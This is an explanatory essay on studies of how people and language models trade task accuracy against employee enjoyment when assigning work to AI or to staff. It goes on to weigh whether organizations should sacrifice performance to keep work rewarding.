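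Managers may often have to choose between performance and enjoyable work. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used language models to extend the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. The tasks that AI could most plausibly do or speed up tended to be the ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. Tasks less exposed to AI involved more personal contact.

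### A manager with two numbers

Collins and colleagues asked participants to assign a series of special projects. Each project could go to an AI system or to an employee, who would do it instead of their usual work. Participants saw two numbers:

- The accuracy difference is the employee's expected accuracy minus the AI's. An accuracy of 0 means that a worker will definitely not do the task well, and 100 means that they will do it as well as possible.
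- The enjoyment score compares the project with the employee's usual work, from −100 (much less enjoyable) to 100 (much more enjoyable).

The 315 projects combined accuracy differences from −35 to 35 with enjoyment scores across the whole scale. Each participant assigned 63 of them. The first experiment had 200 participants. The second had another 600, who also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes for the organization.

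The instructions ruled out some practical reasons for caring about enjoyment. Participants were told to assume that the accuracy figure already included any extra effort from an employee who liked the work, and that each project involved a different, randomly chosen employee. So a manager couldn't use enjoyable projects to get better work out of people or to keep a valued employee from quitting. If participants followed the instructions, they valued enjoyment for the employee's sake.

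### Three and a half points of enjoyment

The researchers fitted a logistic model, which has the same form as the model of partner choice in the target-catching game:

log [P(employee) / P(AI)] = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy difference + b₂ × enjoyment

Here b₀ is any general leaning toward the employee or the AI. The estimates were 0.09 for b₁ and 0.03 for b₂, and the quantities they multiply both clearly influenced the choices.

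Before rounding, the exchange rate, b₁ ÷ b₂, is 3.46 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy (95% confidence interval 3.11 to 3.87). About 35 points of enjoyment therefore cancel out a 10-point accuracy advantage for the AI.

The exchange rate depends on the scales. If enjoyment had run from −10 to 10, the same choices would have given a rate of about 0.35. The rate is easier to interpret as a limit on how much accuracy people will give up. Collins and colleagues don't report b₀, but if it is zero, the highest possible enjoyment score offsets an accuracy gap of about 29 points. With a larger gap, most people would choose the AI however much the employee would enjoy the project.

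People gave more weight to sparing someone unpleasant work than to giving them pleasant work. The exchange rate was 3.01 points of enjoyment per point of accuracy for projects the employee would enjoy less than their usual work, and 4.05 for those they would enjoy more. So about 30 points of dislike offset a 10-point accuracy advantage for the employee, while it took about 40 points of enjoyment to offset the same advantage for the AI. Collins and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, although here the loss would fall on someone else.

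Showing people exact numbers may have encouraged them to do arithmetic. To check this, the researchers showed 39 more people only the positions on the two scales. Their exchange rate was 2.85, compared with 3.23 for people who had seen the numbers for the same projects. The difference wasn't significant, but a moderate difference could have gone undetected in a group this small.

### Low stakes and high stakes

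The exchange rate roughly doubled between low and high stakes. The last two columns follow from the reported rates if b₀ is zero.

| Stakes | Exchange rate | Enjoyment that offsets a 10-point accuracy gap | Largest accuracy gap that enjoyment can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 3.46 | 35 | 29 |
| Low | 2.96 | 30 | 34 |
| Medium | 4.03 | 40 | 25 |
| High | 6.11 | 61 | 16 |

Suppose the AI is 10 points more accurate at a project that the employee would enjoy 45 points more than their usual work. At low stakes, the accuracy gap is worth 10 × 2.96 = 29.6 points of enjoyment, which is less than 45, so the model favors the employee. At high stakes, it is worth 61.1 points, so the model favors the AI.

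Both majorities would be small. The weight on enjoyment, b₂, was 0.027 at low stakes and 0.018 at high stakes, so the log-odds of choosing the employee are 0.027 × (45 − 29.6) = 0.42 at low stakes and 0.018 × (45 − 61.1) = −0.29 at high stakes. About 60% of people would choose the employee at low stakes and 43% at high stakes.

Between low and medium stakes, the weight on enjoyment hardly changed (0.027 and 0.026), so the exchange rate rose because people cared more about accuracy. Between medium and high stakes, the weight on enjoyment fell by almost a third, while the weight on accuracy implied by the reported figures stayed about the same. People seem to have given less weight to the employee's enjoyment only when the project was very important. Even then, they cared more about sparing someone unpleasant work than about providing pleasant work. This difference wasn't significant at low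 stakes.

### Language models as managers

Companies may ask language models for advice on assigning work or let the models assign it. Collins and colleagues gave 21 models nearly the same instructions and had each model decide on every project 40 times.

When the stakes were not stated, most of the models also traded accuracy for enjoyment, but they differed widely. Thirteen had exchange rates that differed significantly from people's. Eight of these required more enjoyment per point of accuracy than people did, with rates from about 4 to 25. GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker and gave enjoyment only slight weight. Grok 4.20 mostly gave the employee a project only if they would both do it better and enjoy it. Six models gave more weight to providing pleasant work than to preventing unpleasant work, while people did the reverse.

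The stakes also affected the models' choices more than people's. People's exchange rate rose by about 3 points from low to high stakes, while the median rise among the models was 18 points. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight relative to accuracy than people did, but at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment at high stakes.

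People saw projects with all three labels, which may have encouraged them to treat the labels differently. The models saw each project separately, so that can't explain their larger swings. However, the researchers compared each model with an average over hundreds of people. That average wouldn't reveal someone who always chose the more accurate worker, so some individuals may be as extreme as the models.

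Extreme views do more harm in a model that many companies use, because the model could apply the same strict policy to thousands of employees, while a strict human manager affects only one department. A company that switched models might also change how much its employees' enjoyment counts without anyone deciding to. With some of these models, an employer who labeled every project as high-stakes would remove enjoyment from the decision altogether. On low-stakes projects, the model may instead give up more accuracy than the employer would want.

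Employees could also end up with pleasant work that matters little. Both people and models favored the employee's enjoyment most when the stakes were low, and assigned important projects more strictly by accuracy. As AI systems improve, fewer important projects would go to people, who might enjoy the remaining work but no longer feel useful.

A model's priorities can also depend on how the request is worded, and Collins and colleagues used only one set of instructions. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 mostly older models distribute tasks among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Most of the 20 favored productive recipients at the expense of equality. Threats or temptations in the prompt made them distribute tasks more equally, while limiting the length of their answers had the opposite effect. On an overall score that multiplied a measure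 of equality by a measure of productivity, the best model got 30.1, while a simple rule that gave each task to whichever recipient had received the fewest got 36.5. The recipients were models, so the study didn't involve anyone's enjoyment, but it suggests that an employer who wants a particular balance should write it down as a rule, which employees could then read and challenge.

### Choosing for someone else

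The exchange rates come from hypothetical decisions. Being generous was easy because participants earned about $12 an hour whatever they chose, no organization lost anything, and no employee had to do a dull project. But an enjoyment score of −60 may affect people less than a colleague's visible disappointment would. The researchers recruited Americans online and didn't select them for management experience. Participants also saw only two numbers on the screen, and may have felt they were supposed to use both.

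Most importantly, participants were choosing for someone else, so we can't assume that employees would accept the same trade-off for their own work. An employee gets the enjoyment but may also be blamed for a poor result. In the target-catching game, people rejected a high-scoring partner they had to play with themselves, but many Lego builders were happy to let a robot choose their jobs if this saved time.

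Surveys show that people want to keep some work for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about tasks they might hand over to an AI agent, from booking travel to emotional support. People who feared that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the agent and expected savings.

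*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 202 workers who rated tasks from their own occupations. The more pointless a task seemed, the more they wanted AI to do all of it. This desire was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness. Workers also thought AI needed less of their help with pointless tasks, so handing these over might please them without making the results worse. Neither survey asked people how much quality they would give up to keep a task they liked.

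*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a choice. In its experiment, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An Advisor suggested offers, a Coach commented on the player's own offers, and a Delegate traded on the player's behalf. All three used the same language model, which traded better than people did. Players most often preferred the Advisor (44%), and only 19% preferred the Delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only with access to the Delegate, because players often changed or ignored the model's good offers when using the other two.

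The evidence that players gained from delegating their own moves was only suggestive, so it is unclear whether people gave up points to stay in control. The benefit to others was clearer. When some players used the Delegate, players who traded without AI help gained 21.6% more. Someone who preferred to trade for themselves may therefore have given up few of their own points, while the rest of the group missed out on more.

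### Should a designer give up performance?

In 1973, Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, asked whether there should be "a deliberate sacrifice of effectiveness and efficiency" to make work rewarding and enjoyable. Collins and colleagues quote this question but don't recommend an answer. Their experiments don't settle whether people should make such a sacrifice, but they show that many would make it for someone else.

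One reason to give up some performance for enjoyable work is that work fills much of people's lives. If an AI writes a slightly better report, the customer benefits a little, but the person who used to enjoy writing reports may be worse off every day. Judging the change only by the report's quality misses that loss, even when it is greater than the gain. Work also provides more than pay. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people without ordinary jobs and reports that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. Losing a job involuntarily harms people's life satisfaction and health, only partly because of the lost income.

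Defenders of performance can accept all this and still want the better worker to do the job. The organization could use the gains to pay people more or shorten their hours, and people could look for enjoyment elsewhere. Chan and colleagues report that retirees generally do well if they chose to retire, and that hobbies and volunteering can provide many of the same benefits as work. Scripter (2024) helps the defenders' case in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* by arguing that automation may remove some chances to achieve something at work without reducing people's chances overall, and that only an overall loss would give a strong reason to hold AI back.

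But most of this evidence concerns people who have left their jobs. An employee who now spends the day checking an AI's reports has lost the enjoyable part of the work without gaining any free time. Compensation also helps only if employees get it, and Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone isn't enough. They find that wellbeing depends heavily on whether people chose their situation. That is a reason to ask employees which tasks they want to keep, though not to grant every request.

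The case against giving up performance for enjoyment is much stronger when the errors harm other people. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about AI tools for detecting melanoma, argues that clinicians have at least a presumptive duty to use the most accurate information available. Suppose an AI reads skin images 10 points more accurately than a dermatologist who loves reading them. At the high-stakes exchange rate, an enjoyment score of 62 would be enough to favor the dermatologist. If a point of accuracy means one more correct reading per hundred, ten more patients in every hundred would then get a wrong reading, without being consulted or sharing in the enjoyment.

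Collins and colleagues described high-stakes projects as very important for the organization and didn't mention harm to anyone outside it, so participants may not have considered such harm. People might insist on much more accuracy if they knew that a patient would suffer from the mistakes.

People who favor giving up some performance for enjoyable work can agree about the skin images and still defend the trade for an internal newsletter, where a duller article does little harm. They can also argue that keeping people involved in the work may protect performance later. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on AI in medicine, describes the risk that clinicians who rely too much on AI lose the skills they need to notice its errors, and that new clinicians never learn them. But this risk is a reason to give clinicians the cases that teach them the most, which may not be the ones they enjoy.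 The AI could also check their answers to protect patients from mistakes.

An exchange rate on its own is a poor rule for cases like these, because enough enjoyment can outweigh a serious loss of accuracy. A designer could instead set a minimum accuracy and consider enjoyment only among workers who reach it. Gao and colleagues did something similar in Honor of Kings, where their agents helped with a player's personal goals only if the team's chances of winning were good enough. For the newsletter, the minimum could be low. For the skin images, it might be the accuracy of the best available reader, so enjoyment would matter only if two readers were equally good. The people who would suffer from the errors should help set the minimum, because employers have a reason to set it too high and employees have a reason to set it too low.
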